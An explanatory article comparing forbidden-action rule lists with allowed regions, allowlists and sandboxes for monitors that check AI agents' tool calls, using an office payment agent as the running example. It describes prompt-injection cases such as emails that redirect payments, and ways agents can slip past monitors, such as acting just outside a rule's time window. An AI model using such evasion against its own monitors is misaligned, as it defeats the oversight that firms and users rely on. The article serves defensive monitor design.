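# Rule lists and allowed regions: two ways to catch unsafe actions of AI agents that nobody foresaw

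## Two ways to restrict an agent: forbidden lists and allowed regions

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to complete a task set by a person, often through many steps such as opening files, sending web requests or moving money. Most agents in use today run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. An agent's mistake, such as a wrong payment, has consequences that a user can't ignore the way they can ignore a chatbot's bad answer. Developers therefore add a monitor, which is a program that checks what the agent is about to do and allows, flags or blocks it.

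People can describe an agent's limits to a monitor in two ways. A rule list describes unsafe cases, and the monitor lets through any action that matches no rule. An allowed region is a set of permitted actions, states or behaviours, and the monitor flags anything outside it. Both can give the same verdict on cases that people foresaw, but they can differ on the rest. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, a survey of 21 production agent systems, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) argue that users cannot specify in advance every permission an agent will need, because new sub-goals arise and circumstances change while it works. Harms are similarly hard to list in advance. An agent will eventually propose a novel unsafe action, which is one of a kind absent from the rules and examples used to build the monitor.

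### An office agent and its monitor

An agent that handles a small firm's paperwork might read its email, edit files on the shared drive and pay invoices. When a paper supplier sends a routine bill for £480, the agent opens the message, looks up the supplier's bank details in a register, pays the bill and files the receipt.

An action is one step that can change something outside the agent, usually a tool call with its arguments, such as "pay £480 to Harrow Paper, account ending 2207". *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) defines an action as a type from a finite set (here, "pay") together with its data (the amount, payee and account). The data can be any text or number, so even a few tools allow infinitely many actions. Nobody can check them all individually, so both rule lists and allowed regions have to consist of conditions, such as "any payment above £5,000".

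The state is the set of facts about the agent's surroundings that matter for safety at a given moment, such as the bank balance, which bills the firm has already paid, and who can open the salary folder. A trajectory is the sequence of actions and observations in one run. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025), which presents a language for writing agent rules, represents a trajectory as a chain of states joined by actions. The action $a_0$ takes the agent from its starting state $s_0$ to $s_1$, $a_1$ takes it to $s_2$, and so on until the run ends in $s_n$. In that paper, $s_i$ is the agent's own picture of the situation, which the language model builds from its latest observation. Safety depends more on the facts than on this picture, because an agent that has lost track of yesterday's payment may be about to pay the same bill twice.

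The monitor checks each action that the agent proposes before it runs. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026), the agent, in state $s_k$, proposes a tool call $t_k$. The monitor suspends the call, computes the state that it would produce, $s'_{k+1} = \Delta(s_k, t_k)$, and tests that state. If the state passes, the call runs and the projected state becomes the current one. If it fails, the monitor discards the projected state and returns feedback so that the agent can try something else.

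The order matters because many of these actions are irreversible, and an alarm raised after a transfer can't prevent it. But deciding before execution can also block acceptable actions. For example, one requirement might be that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. At the moment of payment, nobody has broken this requirement yet, so a monitor that blocks the payment as a precaution also blocks payments that would have been confirmed. Ray shows that no monitor that decides before execution can enforce this requirement without interfering with compliant runs. This limit applies equally to forbidden lists and allowed regions.

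A monitor can flag an action without blocking it. In *RATION* (2026), a proposal for risk-based access control, the monitor blocks any call that breaks an explicit constraint. If the agent only exceeds a behavioural threshold, the monitor holds the call and asks the agent to reconsider, then multiplies that threshold by 1.5 so that the same level of activity doesn't trigger another interruption. When a rule matches in AgentSpec, the system can involve the user, prompt the model to examine its own plan, invoke a different action or stop the run.

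### The default

Wang, Poskitt and Sun illustrate their rule language with a user who asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, but there may be other Bobs. The rule has a trigger (a transfer), a condition (the recipient is not a family member) and a consequence (ask the user). A transfer to the son goes through, but the agent has to ask the user before it transfers money to a new colleague who is also called Bob. If the agent instead bought a gift card and emailed the code to the colleague, the purchase would go through, because the rule is triggered only by transfers.

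The condition in that rule, "not a family member", is itself the outside of an allowed region. Among transfers, the rule permits those to a known set of recipients and flags all others. Among actions in general, it is one entry in a rule list. Either form can be rewritten as the other. If $A$ is the set of all possible actions and $L$ is the set of those that match some rule, a rule list permits the region $A \setminus L$. Likewise, an allowed region $R$ is a rule list with a single entry, "block everything outside $R$". The two approaches therefore differ in their default, meaning the verdict on an action that the author never considered, rather than in the shape of the restriction.

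A rule list for the office agent might forbid paying more than £5,000, emailing the salary file to outside addresses, and deleting account books. An allowed region might permit the agent to read mail, answer people in the firm's address book, edit files in the invoices folder, and pay registered suppliers the amount billed. In the table below, "listed" means that whoever wrote the restrictions had the case in mind.

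| Case | Example | Rule list | Allowed region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, listed | Emailing the salary file to a stranger | Blocks it | Flags it |
| Unsafe, unlisted | Changing a supplier's bank details because an email asked for it | Lets it through | Flags it |
| Safe, listed | Paying Harrow Paper its usual £480 | Lets it through | Lets it through |
| Safe, unlisted | Filling in a courier's web form to return a faulty printer | Lets it through | Flags it (a false alarm) |

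The second row shows why a firm would want an allowed region. After the change of bank details, every later payment names a registered supplier, is for the usual amount, and is far below £5,000, so no rule ever matches and the money goes to a thief each month. The fourth row shows the drawback, which is unavoidable because a monitor that flags whatever its author overlooked will also flag harmless actions.

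The second row also assumes that the allowed region is narrow enough to exclude the fraudulent edit. If the author had permitted edits "anywhere in the accounts folder", and the supplier register were kept there, the edit would fall inside the region and pass. Even a well-placed boundary helps only if the monitor can determine which side an action is on. One of Ray's example policies forbids emailing personal information to anyone who is not on an approved list. The monitor can look up whether the recipient is on the list, but a classifier has to judge from the message's meaning whether it contains personal information, and the classifier will sometimes be wrong.

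### The same argument in computer security

Security engineers debated this long before AI agents existed. Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), set out eight design principles, including "fail-safe defaults", which they credit to E. Glaser in 1965: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." They argue that designers of a large system will give some objects too little thought, and it is safer if those objects are inaccessible by default. They add that a faulty mechanism for granting permission tends to refuse access, which somebody soon notices, while a faulty mechanism for excluding people tends to let them in, which may go unnoticed in normal use.

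Marcus Ranum, who built early firewalls, argued more heatedly against forbidden lists. *The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security* (2005) begins with "default permit" and "enumerating badness", his name for listing everything harmful. A typical antivirus package of the time recognised over 75,000 viruses, while he had about 30 legitimate programs on his own machine, and it seemed perverse to him to track the longer list. He also describes a client who wanted to divert known attacks away from an online banking server. Ranum persuaded them to instead divert every request that did not match a complete list of well-formed addresses, and he reports that the site held up well. This is one consultant's account of one site, but it shows how a filter can work without knowledge of any attack.

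Within days, Quest (2005) pointed out a weakness in the counting argument in a mailing-list exchange with Ranum. Quest agreed that listing the good works far better where it is possible, but objected that often it is not. In Quest's account, a company installs such a filter on a network that nobody fully understands any more, many things break, and the company gives up on the product. Ranum replied that he had never called default deny a silver bullet, only better than the alternative, and that it would not suit a service provider.

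Both men's points apply to agents, but unevenly. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) examines current agent defences using the 1975 principles, including fail-safe defaults. Ranum's arithmetic still holds where the legitimate actions are few and regular. The office agent pays perhaps forty suppliers, and there are endless accounts it should not pay. But nobody can list all the acceptable emails it might send. Saltzer and Schroeder expected wrongful refusals to come to light quickly. People do notice refusals, but a user who sees too many of them clicks "always allow", and Wang, Li and Tian describe how such clicks widen an agent's permissions with nothing to narrow them again. Products differ in how tightly they restrict agents. In the same survey, the coding assistant Aider has no sandbox, while OpenAI's Codex runs in a container cut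 off from the network.

### Where to draw the region

A region can be a set of actions, a set of states, or a set of points in a numerical representation of behaviour. This choice determines which mistakes the monitor can detect.

An allowed region is simplest to define over single actions. The monitor in *RATION* blocks any call to a tool that is not on an allow-list. This check needs only the call itself. But if an agent pays a bill twice, the two payments are identical actions, with the same recipient, amount and reference. A region of single actions therefore cannot include one and exclude the other.

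An allowed region of states can distinguish the first payment of a bill from a second. The condition "No bill has more than one payment against it" holds after the first payment and fails after the second, so a monitor that checks the state each action would produce, as in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, stops the second. Ray gives a similar policy, a daily cap on the total any one recipient can receive, which catches ten payments of £900 that a limit of £1,000 per payment would miss. The monitor must keep an accurate record of the state and predict how each action will change it, which is easy for a ledger but mostly guesswork for the consequences of an email.

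The remaining option uses no written condition. A model can turn a text or an action into an embedding, a list of numbers (often about a thousand) that tends to be similar for similar items. The developer collects examples of safe behaviour, and an algorithm fits a region around their embeddings. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) did this with roughly 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones. They argue that defenders should model what is safe instead of cataloguing what is harmful. Their system classifies text (prompts and model outputs), so their results are evidence about the method more than about agents. For the office agent, such a monitor would compare the change of bank details with months of ordinary edits and flag it if it was far from all of them, so nobody would have to foresee the fraud. However, people can't read the region's boundary, and the method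 relies on distance to indicate danger, even though many unusual actions are harmless.

Rule lists can use the same spaces, so the choice of space is separate from the choice of default. AgentSpec rules, for example, can fire on a change of state as well as on an action.

### Counting the errors

Two rates describe the performance of a monitor that either flags an action or allows it. Coverage, also called recall, is the share of unsafe actions that it flags. The false alarm rate is the share of safe actions that it flags. Either rate is easy to perfect alone, since flagging every action gives full coverage and flagging none avoids all false alarms.

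Many monitors, especially those built on embeddings, give a suspicion score instead of a yes-or-no answer, and the firm picks a threshold above which the monitor flags an action. The counts below are invented and represent 1,020 actions of the office agent, sorted by score.

| Suspicion score (invented counts) | Unsafe actions | Safe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | 12 | 10 |
| High | 4 | 40 |
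| Medium | 3 | 150 |
| Low | 1 | 800 |
| Total | 20 | 1,000 |

If the monitor flags only the top row, its coverage is 12 in 20, or 60%, and its false alarm rate is 1%. Adding the second row raises these to 80% and 5%, and adding the third raises them to 95% and 20%. The false alarm rate at the threshold that catches 95% of unsafe cases is called FPR@95, and here it is 20%. Ganguly and colleagues consider it particularly important for safety because it measures what share of legitimate requests are wrongly flagged when high coverage is required.

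AUROC summarizes the monitor's performance across all thresholds in one number. It is the chance that the monitor scores a random unsafe case as more suspicious than a random safe one, with ties counting half; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table has 20 × 1,000 = 20,000 such pairs. Each of the twelve unsafe actions in the top row outscores 990 safe ones and ties with 10, for 995 points. Each unsafe action in the lower rows gets 970, 875 or 400 points, depending on its row. The total is 18,845 points, so the AUROC is 18,845 / 20,000, or about 0.94. Despite this high score, the monitor stops one safe action in five when the firm requires 95% coverage. Because unsafe actions are rare, 200 of its 219 flags at that setting are false alarms.

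Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. Ray states this precisely using a classical result from statistics. For a single decision, each miss rate has a lowest possible false alarm rate, and no rule or combination of rules that uses the same information can go below it. Getting below that limit requires giving the monitor more information, such as the state in addition to the action.

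All these figures depend on which unsafe actions were in the test. Suppose the twelve in the top row were kinds the monitor's builders had anticipated, and the other eight were novel. With the threshold at "very high", the monitor then catches all the anticipated actions and none of the novel ones, but its coverage is still 60%.

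## Rule lists: how they work and how much they can cover

Some rules in a rule list check a single action, and others check a sequence of actions. How much harm a list can catch depends on how many kinds of harm each rule covers and how common those kinds are.

### Inside a rule

AgentSpec, the rule language of Wang and colleagues, can express a rule for agents that write and run Python programs. The trigger is the moment before a program runs. The condition is that the program contacts a website that is not on a list of trusted sites and outputs what it receives. The enforcement is to show the program to the user, who decides whether it may run. For example, if the agent writes a few lines that download a page from an unlisted site and print the text, the monitor pauses the agent until the user decides.

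A condition holds only if all its parts do, so adding a part makes a rule narrower. Adding a rule makes the list wider, because one matching rule is enough. Each part is a small function that returns true or false, and writing these functions is most of the difficulty. The function that looks for untrusted sites reads the program's text, so it could miss an address that the program assembles while running. Wang and colleagues accept that tracing how data moves through the program would be more accurate, but their simpler checks take about 3 milliseconds, while an average run of the agent takes 25 seconds.

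Some harm arises only from a combination of actions. The office agent may open the salary file to answer the director's question, and it may email outsiders all day, but an outside email just after it has opened the salary file could be a leak. Zhang (2026), in *Why Formal Monitors Fail*, studies rules for such sequences, which have the form

$$\mathbf{G}\,(T \rightarrow \neg\,\mathbf{F}_{[1,k]}\,c)$$

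Here $T$ is the trigger and $c$ is the action that would complete the harm. $\mathbf{G}$ means "at every moment", and $\mathbf{F}_{[1,k]}$ means "at some point in the next $k$ steps". In words, whenever the trigger occurs, the completing action must not follow within $k$ steps. (Zhang's printed formula lacks the "not" sign $\neg$, and without it the rule would demand the harmful action.)

A program can check this rule with a finite automaton, which has a fixed number of states and moves between them as each action arrives. With $k = 5$, the salary rule needs seven states: an idle state, an alarm state, and five that count the steps left in the window. Opening the salary file moves the automaton from idle to "five left". If the agent then edits an invoice, it moves to "four left". If the next action is an outside email, the automaton moves to the alarm state and the monitor blocks the email.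 After five harmless actions, the automaton returns to idle. Opening the file again restarts the count.

The automaton stores only its current state, so it takes little compute to run, but an agent can evade it by waiting. For example, an agent that sends the email on the sixth step breaks no rule. A longer window would catch that email but would also block more ordinary emails.

### What a monitor can enforce from the past alone

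The salary rule suits a monitor because a breach happens at a definite moment. In 2000, the computer scientist Fred Schneider proved that this is a general requirement for monitors that check a program step by step, have no information about its future steps, and can only halt it. Halting a run rules out every way it might have continued. Such a monitor can therefore enforce a policy exactly only if every violation occurs at a definite step and nothing the program does afterwards could remedy it. Computer scientists call such policies safety properties.

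Ray's requirement that a confirmation must eventually follow each payment is not one of them, because a late confirmation may still come, so the requirement is never definitely broken at any given moment. Adding a deadline helps because a monitor can detect when it is missed, but halting the agent then does not produce the confirmation.

Schneider's result also implies that a monitor cannot enforce policies that compare what happened with what might have happened. For example, the firm might want the agent's emails to reveal nothing about salaries. Whether an email reveals anything depends on what the agent would have written if the salaries had been different, and the monitor has data only from the run that happened. The firm can instead use a stricter policy that a monitor can check, such as a ban on all outside email once the agent has opened the salary file, though this will also block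 some harmless messages.

These limits apply only to policies that somebody has stated. A monitor could easily have stopped the fraudulent change to a supplier's bank details, but nobody had written a rule against it.

### AgentSpec in tests

Wang and colleagues wrote rules by hand for three kinds of agent and tested each set on dangerous tasks. For the agent that writes programs, they used RedCode-Exec, which has 30 risky instructions in each of 25 categories, such as copying sensitive files. The agent tried to run code in 422 of the 750 tests, and the rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. The paper's abstract reports over 90%, which is consistent with 333 of 364. That count leaves out two categories in which the agent ran code without the flaw that the instruction asked for. Wang and colleagues inspected the 333 flagged programs and judged 58 of them harmless.

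Without rules, a simulated household robot carried out up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in a category. Twelve rules reduced this to zero in all ten categories, while the robot's success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. Rules for a self-driving system prevented every violation in eight traffic scenarios.

However, Wang and colleagues based the hand-written rules for the programming agent on the benchmark's own descriptions of the risks, and they tested the other two sets on hazards that those rules addressed. The tests therefore show that the rules work as intended, but they include no real examples of harm that the rule writers had not foreseen. Wang and colleagues note that novel risks will need additional rules.

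The rules did worse in a later test. *AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied expert-written AgentSpec rules to newly collected runs from the same two benchmarks. The rules were much too narrow for household robots, where they raised no false alarms but missed 35 of 52 unsafe runs. They were too broad for programs, where they missed only one of 38 unsafe runs, but 31 of their 68 flags were false alarms. The safe programs in this test were meant to resemble unsafe ones, which makes false alarms more likely than in ordinary use.

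Wang and colleagues also asked a language model, OpenAI's o1, to write the rules, using a tenth of the risky cases as examples. Its rules caught 87% of the remaining risky programs. Some rules missed cases because they followed the examples too literally, so a rule against deleting critical configuration files might recognise only the files named in the examples. Other rules were too broad, such as one for the robot that banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. The robot results are hard to interpret because the paper gives 95.56% as both the precision (the share of flags that were correct) and the share of risky cases stopped, but it also gives a recall (the share of risky cases caught) of 71%.

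### A ceiling on coverage

If every rule catches exactly one pattern of unsafe behaviour, the most that a list can catch follows from simple counting. Let $p_1 \ge p_2 \ge p_3 \ge \dots$ be the shares of all unsafe actions that belong to each pattern, from the commonest down. A list of $n$ rules catches at most $n$ patterns, and no choice of $n$ patterns has a larger combined share than the $n$ commonest. So coverage cannot exceed

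$$C_n = p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n$$

A list reaches this ceiling only if its authors know which patterns are commonest and their rules work perfectly.

The ceiling matters most when there are many rare patterns. Suppose there are 1,000 patterns and each one's frequency is proportional to 1/rank, so the second is half as common as the first and the tenth is a tenth as common. Word frequencies in ordinary text roughly follow this curve, but nobody has shown that unsafe agent actions do, so it is only an assumption here. The shares must add up to 1, and the sum $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/1000$ is about 7.49, so the most common pattern has a share of 1/7.49, or about 13%.

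| Number of rules | Highest possible coverage |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13% |
| 10 | 39% |
| 24 | 50% |
| 100 | 69% |
| About 470 | 90% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

The first ten rules cover 39% of unsafe actions, and the next ninety add only 30 percentage points. With 10,000 patterns instead of 1,000, a hundred rules would cover 53%. These percentages count every unsafe action equally. If the rare ones do the most damage, a list aimed at the common ones prevents a smaller share of the harm than the share of actions it covers.

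A rule that catches many patterns at once is not subject to this limit. One AgentSpec rule for the household robot stops it from pouring liquid onto any object that is not on a list of things that may get wet. It prevented 96 dangerous scenarios. Like the rule about transfers to family members, it contains a small allowed region. With rules of this sort, $C_n$ has to be calculated from the best $n$ groups of patterns, and a group can be as large as the rule's author is willing to make it. But the AgentSpec rule also stops the robot from pouring water into a safe container that somebody forgot to list.

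### Eight rules against eight models

Zhang states the limit of one pattern per rule as a theorem and tests it on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an agent reads. The attacks came from AgentDojo, a test environment that simulates a bank and an office. Zhang ran them against an agent built on GPT-4o-mini, collected 847 trajectories, and mined eight sequence rules from them, each with a five-step window. Zhang then ran the same attacks against agents built on eight models and measured the share that the unchanged rules caught.

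The table below also shows how widely each model's attacks are spread across patterns, measured by the entropy $H = -\sum p_i \log_2 p_i$, in bits. Entropy is 0 if all attacks follow one pattern, and $\log_2 m$ if they divide equally among $m$ patterns.

| Model | Entropy (bits) | Reported ceiling for eight rules | Observed coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-chat | 0.19 | 98% | 75% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.24 | 97% | 69% |
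| GPT-4.1 | 0.31 | 95% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.38 | 93% | 50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.72 | 84% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 79% | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.64 | 31% | 13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.81 | 27% | 6% |

The fall from 75% to 6% matters to anyone who plans to write rules for one model and reuse them for another. Zhang finds a correlation of −0.87 between entropy and coverage, and concludes that spread-out attacks put a hard limit on what rules can do. But the ceiling did not limit coverage for most of these models. Six had ceilings of 79% or more, yet their coverage ranged from 75% to 25%. Zhang attributes these gaps to rules that fitted GPT-4o-mini's attacks better than other models', and to the loss of two of the eight rules, which had to be switched off because they flagged more than 5% of harmless tasks.

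Zhang's further claim, that high entropy by itself caps coverage, is false. Low entropy does guarantee that a few rules can go far, because the commonest pattern must have a share of at least $2^{-H}$. High entropy guarantees nothing in the other direction. Suppose one pattern accounts for 60% of attacks and sixteen others for 2.5% each. The entropy is

$$0.6 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.6} + 16 \times 0.025 \log_2 \frac{1}{0.025} \approx 0.44 + 2.13 = 2.57 \text{ bits}$$

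According to Zhang's corollary, one rule can cover at most half of the attacks whenever entropy is 1 bit or more. But in this example one rule covers 60%, and eight cover 77.5%. Zhang also proposes that, before deployment, firms sample at least 50 attacks, compute their entropy, and expect coverage below 20% if it exceeds 2 bits. A firm that used this test on the attacks in this example would wrongly give up on rules.

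The Gemini figures also have a problem. Zhang sorted 135 attacks that the monitor had missed on Gemini 2.5 Flash into clusters of similar patterns. Seven clusters held six to nine attacks each, 54 in total, and the other 81 attacks resembled nothing else in the sample. The reported 2.81 bits is the entropy of seven equal clusters, so it leaves out those 81 attacks, which are 60% of the misses. Counting each of them as its own pattern raises the entropy to about 5.9 bits. The 27% ceiling cannot come from the same distribution as the 2.81 bits, since eight rules would cover all seven clusters. Across all 135 misses, the eight largest groups make up 41%.

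Zhang also derived new rules from Gemini 2.5 Flash's own attacks, and these did not improve coverage. Zhang takes this as confirmation of the theorem. But a ceiling of 27%, or 41%, is far above 6%, so something else must have kept the new rules from improving coverage.

Zhang extends the ceiling to lists of permitted behaviour, but it doesn't apply to them because they flag any unlisted pattern by default, without needing a rule for each.

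### Estimating the share of unseen attacks

The 81 unmatched attacks are more useful for estimating how likely the next unsafe action is to be of a kind that a firm has never recorded. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 from an idea of Alan Turing's, puts this probability at roughly the share of recorded cases whose kind has appeared only once.

To see why, take one case out of the record and pretend that it has only just happened. It would have been a surprise if no other case in the record was of the same kind, which is true only of kinds recorded once. Repeating this for every case gives the proportion that would have come as a surprise. If $N$ is the number of cases and $N_1$ is the number of kinds seen exactly once, the estimate is

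$$P(\text{next case is of an unseen kind}) \approx \frac{N_1}{N}$$

Of the 135 attacks that got past Zhang's monitor on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 81 (60%) were single attacks that resembled no other in the sample, and the rest formed seven clusters. A list of 88 narrow rules, one for each cluster and each single attack, would catch everything in the sample. But the share of single attacks is also an estimate of how often the next attack will be of a new kind, so about 60% of the next such attacks would still match no rule.

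This number describes only the attacks the monitor missed. The monitor caught about 6% of all attacks on this model, and if those were all of familiar kinds, the share of unseen kinds among all attacks falls to roughly 56%. The number also depends on how similar two attacks must be to count as one kind. Zhang's clustering compared only the sets of tools they used, with a cut-off that Zhang chose, and a looser cut-off would leave fewer single attacks. Finally, the estimate assumes that future attacks come from the same source as past ones. Attackers who learn the rules will avoid triggering them, which will raise the true share of unseen kinds.

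### Rules that grow from failures

A firm can revise its rule list. AutoSpec, a system built by Ma and colleagues, starts with expert rules and a set of runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It finds the runs that the rules classify wrongly and edits the rules to correct those errors. It can narrow a rule by adding a condition or an exception, broaden a rule by dropping a condition, or add a new rule.

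In AutoSpec's example, the first rule flags every program that makes a network call. It wrongly flags nine harmless scripts that download software packages, so AutoSpec looks for a property that these scripts share and unsafe ones lack, and adds an exception for package managers. The revised rule still misses a program that steals a password through an indirect network call, which the original check does not detect. AutoSpec adds a second rule that flags any program that reads credentials and contacts an outside host. A logic solver chooses these properties by searching for the simplest combination that fits the misjudged unsafe runs and none of the misjudged safe ones.

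The method did worse without the solver. On the programs, a version that ranked properties by simple statistics reached an F1 score of 0.20, compared with 0.98 for the full system. (F1 combines precision and coverage in one number, and 1 is perfect.) For robots, the score was 0.76 without the solver and 0.93 with it.

Ma and colleagues also report 0.98 and 0.93 as results on runs kept out of learning, but their counts do not fit this claim. The robot results include all 52 unsafe runs in the dataset, and the program results imply 48 unsafe runs for AutoSpec but 38 for the expert rules. In a separate experiment that is easier to trust, the system learned from a random 70% of the runs and scored 0.96 on the remaining program runs and 0.84 on the remaining robot runs.

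This still doesn't test novel unsafe actions. The unsafe programs came from 25 categories, with at most four from each, so a random split leaves examples of nearly every category in the learning data. Ma and colleagues could have held back whole categories instead. AutoSpec is also limited to the 16 to 24 properties its builders supplied for each domain. It can combine "reads credentials" with "contacts an outside host", but it cannot write a rule for a new kind of harm that no available property describes. Ma and colleagues suggest using the remaining errors to identify missing properties.

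*SHE* (Qu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to more of the software around the agent. Its system can edit the agent's standing instructions, a bank of safety rules, a memory of unresolved failures, and a policy on the use of tools. A language model reads each failed run, attributes the failure to one of the four parts, and proposes a small edit. The system keeps the edit only if safety improves and the agent remains at least as useful.

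Qu and colleagues ran 20 rounds of this on 15 tasks, each with and without several types of attack, and then tested the result on 185 other tasks from the same benchmark. Attacks succeeded 34.6% of the time with no defence, 8.6% with the starting version and 5.5% with the evolved one. Most of the protection came from the starting version, before any learning. The learned rules contributed little by themselves. When the team restored the original rule bank and kept the other changes, attack success rose only to 6.4%.

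The evolved system also had a lower harm score than the starting version on AgentHarm, a separate benchmark of harmful requests not used in the learning (9.8%, down from 19.8%). This is better evidence of generalisation than a random split, because the tasks came from a different source. But it does not show that the rules themselves extend to unforeseen cases, because a new benchmark can contain familiar kinds of harm and the improvement came from all four parts of the system together.

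What such a system learns also depends on who decides what counts as a failure. In one learning task, a user asks the agent to download the best note-taking app to their phone. Many users would call it a false alarm to flag the installation, but the benchmark classifies it as unsafe, so the system learned to recommend apps and leave the installation to the user.

### Searching for gaps before they cause harm

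A developer would rather find the gaps before they cause failures. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) presents SafeAudit, a system built to do this. For a given set of tools, a language model lists sequences of tool calls that a real user might need and works out how each could go wrong. An agent might pick the wrong match in a search, act on outdated details, or fail to check that an action has worked. The model then turns each possibility into specific test cases, with different users and business situations.

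To find out whether these cases add anything, Chen and colleagues first extract rules from an existing benchmark. Each rule is a short instruction about what the agent must or must not do, and together the rules are enough to make the agent safe on every case in that benchmark. The researchers then give the agent these rules and run it on the new cases. Across three older models and twelve environments with 500 cases each, the agent still behaved unsafely in 5.6% to 78% of cases. GPT-5, the most reliable of five stronger models, behaved unsafely in 6.6% to 13.4% of cases.

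In one failure, a user asks the agent to reply to an emailed invoice and use the payment link from that email. The agent replies to the right email but takes the link from a different, forwarded one. Each step looks normal on its own. A rule requiring the link and the invoice to come from the same message could catch the mistake, but its author would have to think of that check.

Of the studies here, Chen and colleagues' comes closest to testing kinds of failure absent from the source of the rules. They classified each remaining unsafe case by what went wrong, where in the sequence it happened, and in what situation. In most environments, over half of these cases had no equivalent in the original benchmark. Their standard for novelty is fairly loose, since a familiar mistake in a new situation counts as new.

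The failure rates do not directly measure the gaps in a rule list, because no program enforced these rules. Chen and colleagues added them to the agent's instructions, and an agent can ignore an instruction that plainly applies, which inflates the rates. But a language model can also apply the spirit of an instruction to a case that its wording does not quite fit. A program that enforced the same rules literally could not do this, so it might miss more unsafe actions. GPT-5's lowest rates are also hard to distinguish from scoring errors, because the model that judged whether each run was safe has a reported accuracy of 91.5%.

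### What a rule can guarantee

Exact rules can provide a guarantee that a trained classifier cannot. If every payment has to pass through a monitor that refuses any payment above £5,000, the agent cannot make a larger one, however cleverly an attacker words an email. A classifier that judges payments from their descriptions can only make such a payment less likely. The guarantee covers only what the rule states, so this rule does not stop smaller fraudulent payments.

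How useful rule lists are depends on how many safety requirements a program can check exactly. A review of 80 agent safety and security benchmarks found that 85% state no requirement precise enough to verify, so they can't be used to estimate that number. The review then examined three benchmarks with more specific policies: τ²-Bench, CAR-bench and MedAgentBench. Exact checks could enforce 74% of their requirements, and 95% of those needed only simple, lightweight checks. In the review's tests, adding the checks made the agents safer without making them less useful. These agents work in specialised domains with a limited set of tools, so the 74% probably doesn't apply to a general assistant that can browse the web and run any program.

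Rules are also easier to inspect and repair than a language model's decisions. Ma and colleagues asked ten practitioners to compare AutoSpec's rules with the decisions of a language model that had seen examples from the same labelled runs. For ease of modification, the practitioners gave the rules 4.83 out of 5 and the language model 2.73. When a rule fails, someone can find the condition responsible and change it. If they reword a model's instructions, they can't be sure what else will change.

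## Allowed actions: permissions, allowlists and sandboxes

Exact checks can enforce permissions as well as prohibitions. An allowlist specifies which tools an agent may use and with what arguments, and the monitor refuses every other call. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this fail-safe default.

### One payment through a written policy

A policy for the office agent might have six entries.

| Tool | Permitted arguments |
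|---|---|
| Read email | Any message in the firm's inbox |
| Send email | Recipients in the firm's address book |
| Read a file | The invoices folder and the supplier register |
| Edit a file | The invoices folder |
| Pay | A supplier and account number that appear together in the register, up to £5,000 |
| Connect to the network | The mail server and the bank |

When Harrow Paper's bill for £480 arrives, the agent opens the message and then the supplier register, and both calls match an allowlist entry. It proposes "pay £480 to Harrow Paper, account ending 2207". The monitor finds the same account number in the register, confirms the amount is below the limit, and lets the call run. The payment tool connects to the bank, a permitted destination, and the agent saves the receipt in the invoices folder.

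Now suppose the message also claims that Harrow Paper has moved to an account ending 9934. If the agent tries to pay that account, the monitor blocks the payment because the supplier and account number do not match the register. If the agent first tries to update the register, the monitor blocks the edit because the register is outside the invoices folder. The policy's author still has to get the details right. For example, a file path can begin in the invoices folder but lead out of it, so the monitor has to check where the path ends.

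*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor of this kind. For each call, it applies the rules for that tool, prohibitions before permissions, and blocks the call if no rule matches. The agent receives an explanation of any refusal so that it can try something else.

The office policy still permits the agent to pay Harrow Paper £4,800, and to pay the same bill twice. The policy's author could not have entered the right amount, because nobody knew what Harrow Paper would charge this month.

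### Sandboxes

A policy over tool calls works only if the monitor covers every tool through which the agent can act. Shi and colleagues note that one version of Progent, which sits between the agent and outside servers, cannot control tools built into the agent. An agent that can run its own programs is even harder to control this way, because one permitted call can do almost anything.

A sandbox, usually maintained by the operating system, restricts such programs from outside by giving them access to only certain files and network connections. If the salary file is not among those files, a program's attempt to open it fails, whatever the program's code looks like.

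Sandboxes are coarse because they control access to files and connections. If the office agent's sandbox allows a connection to the bank, it allows fraudulent payments as well as proper ones. A firm that wants to control both programs and payments therefore needs both a sandbox and a policy over tool calls.

### Policies written for one task

A fixed policy has to suit every task the agent might receive. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, give the example of a payment tool, which an agent needs for issuing a refund but not for summarising an inbox. If the tool stays available while the agent summarises the inbox, a malicious email could persuade it to send money.

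Tsai and Bagdasarian compared fixed policies with Conseca, their system that writes a new policy for each task, in *Contextual Agent Security* (2025). They gave an agent 20 tasks on a Linux computer, all of which required changes to files or emails. Without a policy, the agent completed 14.0 tasks on average. A loose fixed policy, which forbade only deletion, reduced this to 12.2, and a strict one, which forbade all changes, reduced it to zero. With Conseca, the agent completed 12.0. The researchers also planted an email with instructions to forward messages about security problems. Conseca and the strict policy blocked the forwarding when the task did not call for it, but the loose policy allowed it. This result is encouraging, but it rests on a single planted instruction.

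In Conseca, a language model writes the policy before the agent starts work, and an ordinary program enforces it. The model receives the user's request, the tools' documentation, and information that the developer trusts, such as usernames and folder names. It does not receive the text of emails, so an attacker cannot use an email to influence the policy. But if the user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in a manager's email, the model lacks the information to determine which permissions those tasks require.

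Progent lets a language model revise the policy as the agent learns more. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, the system accepts a new policy $P'$ automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

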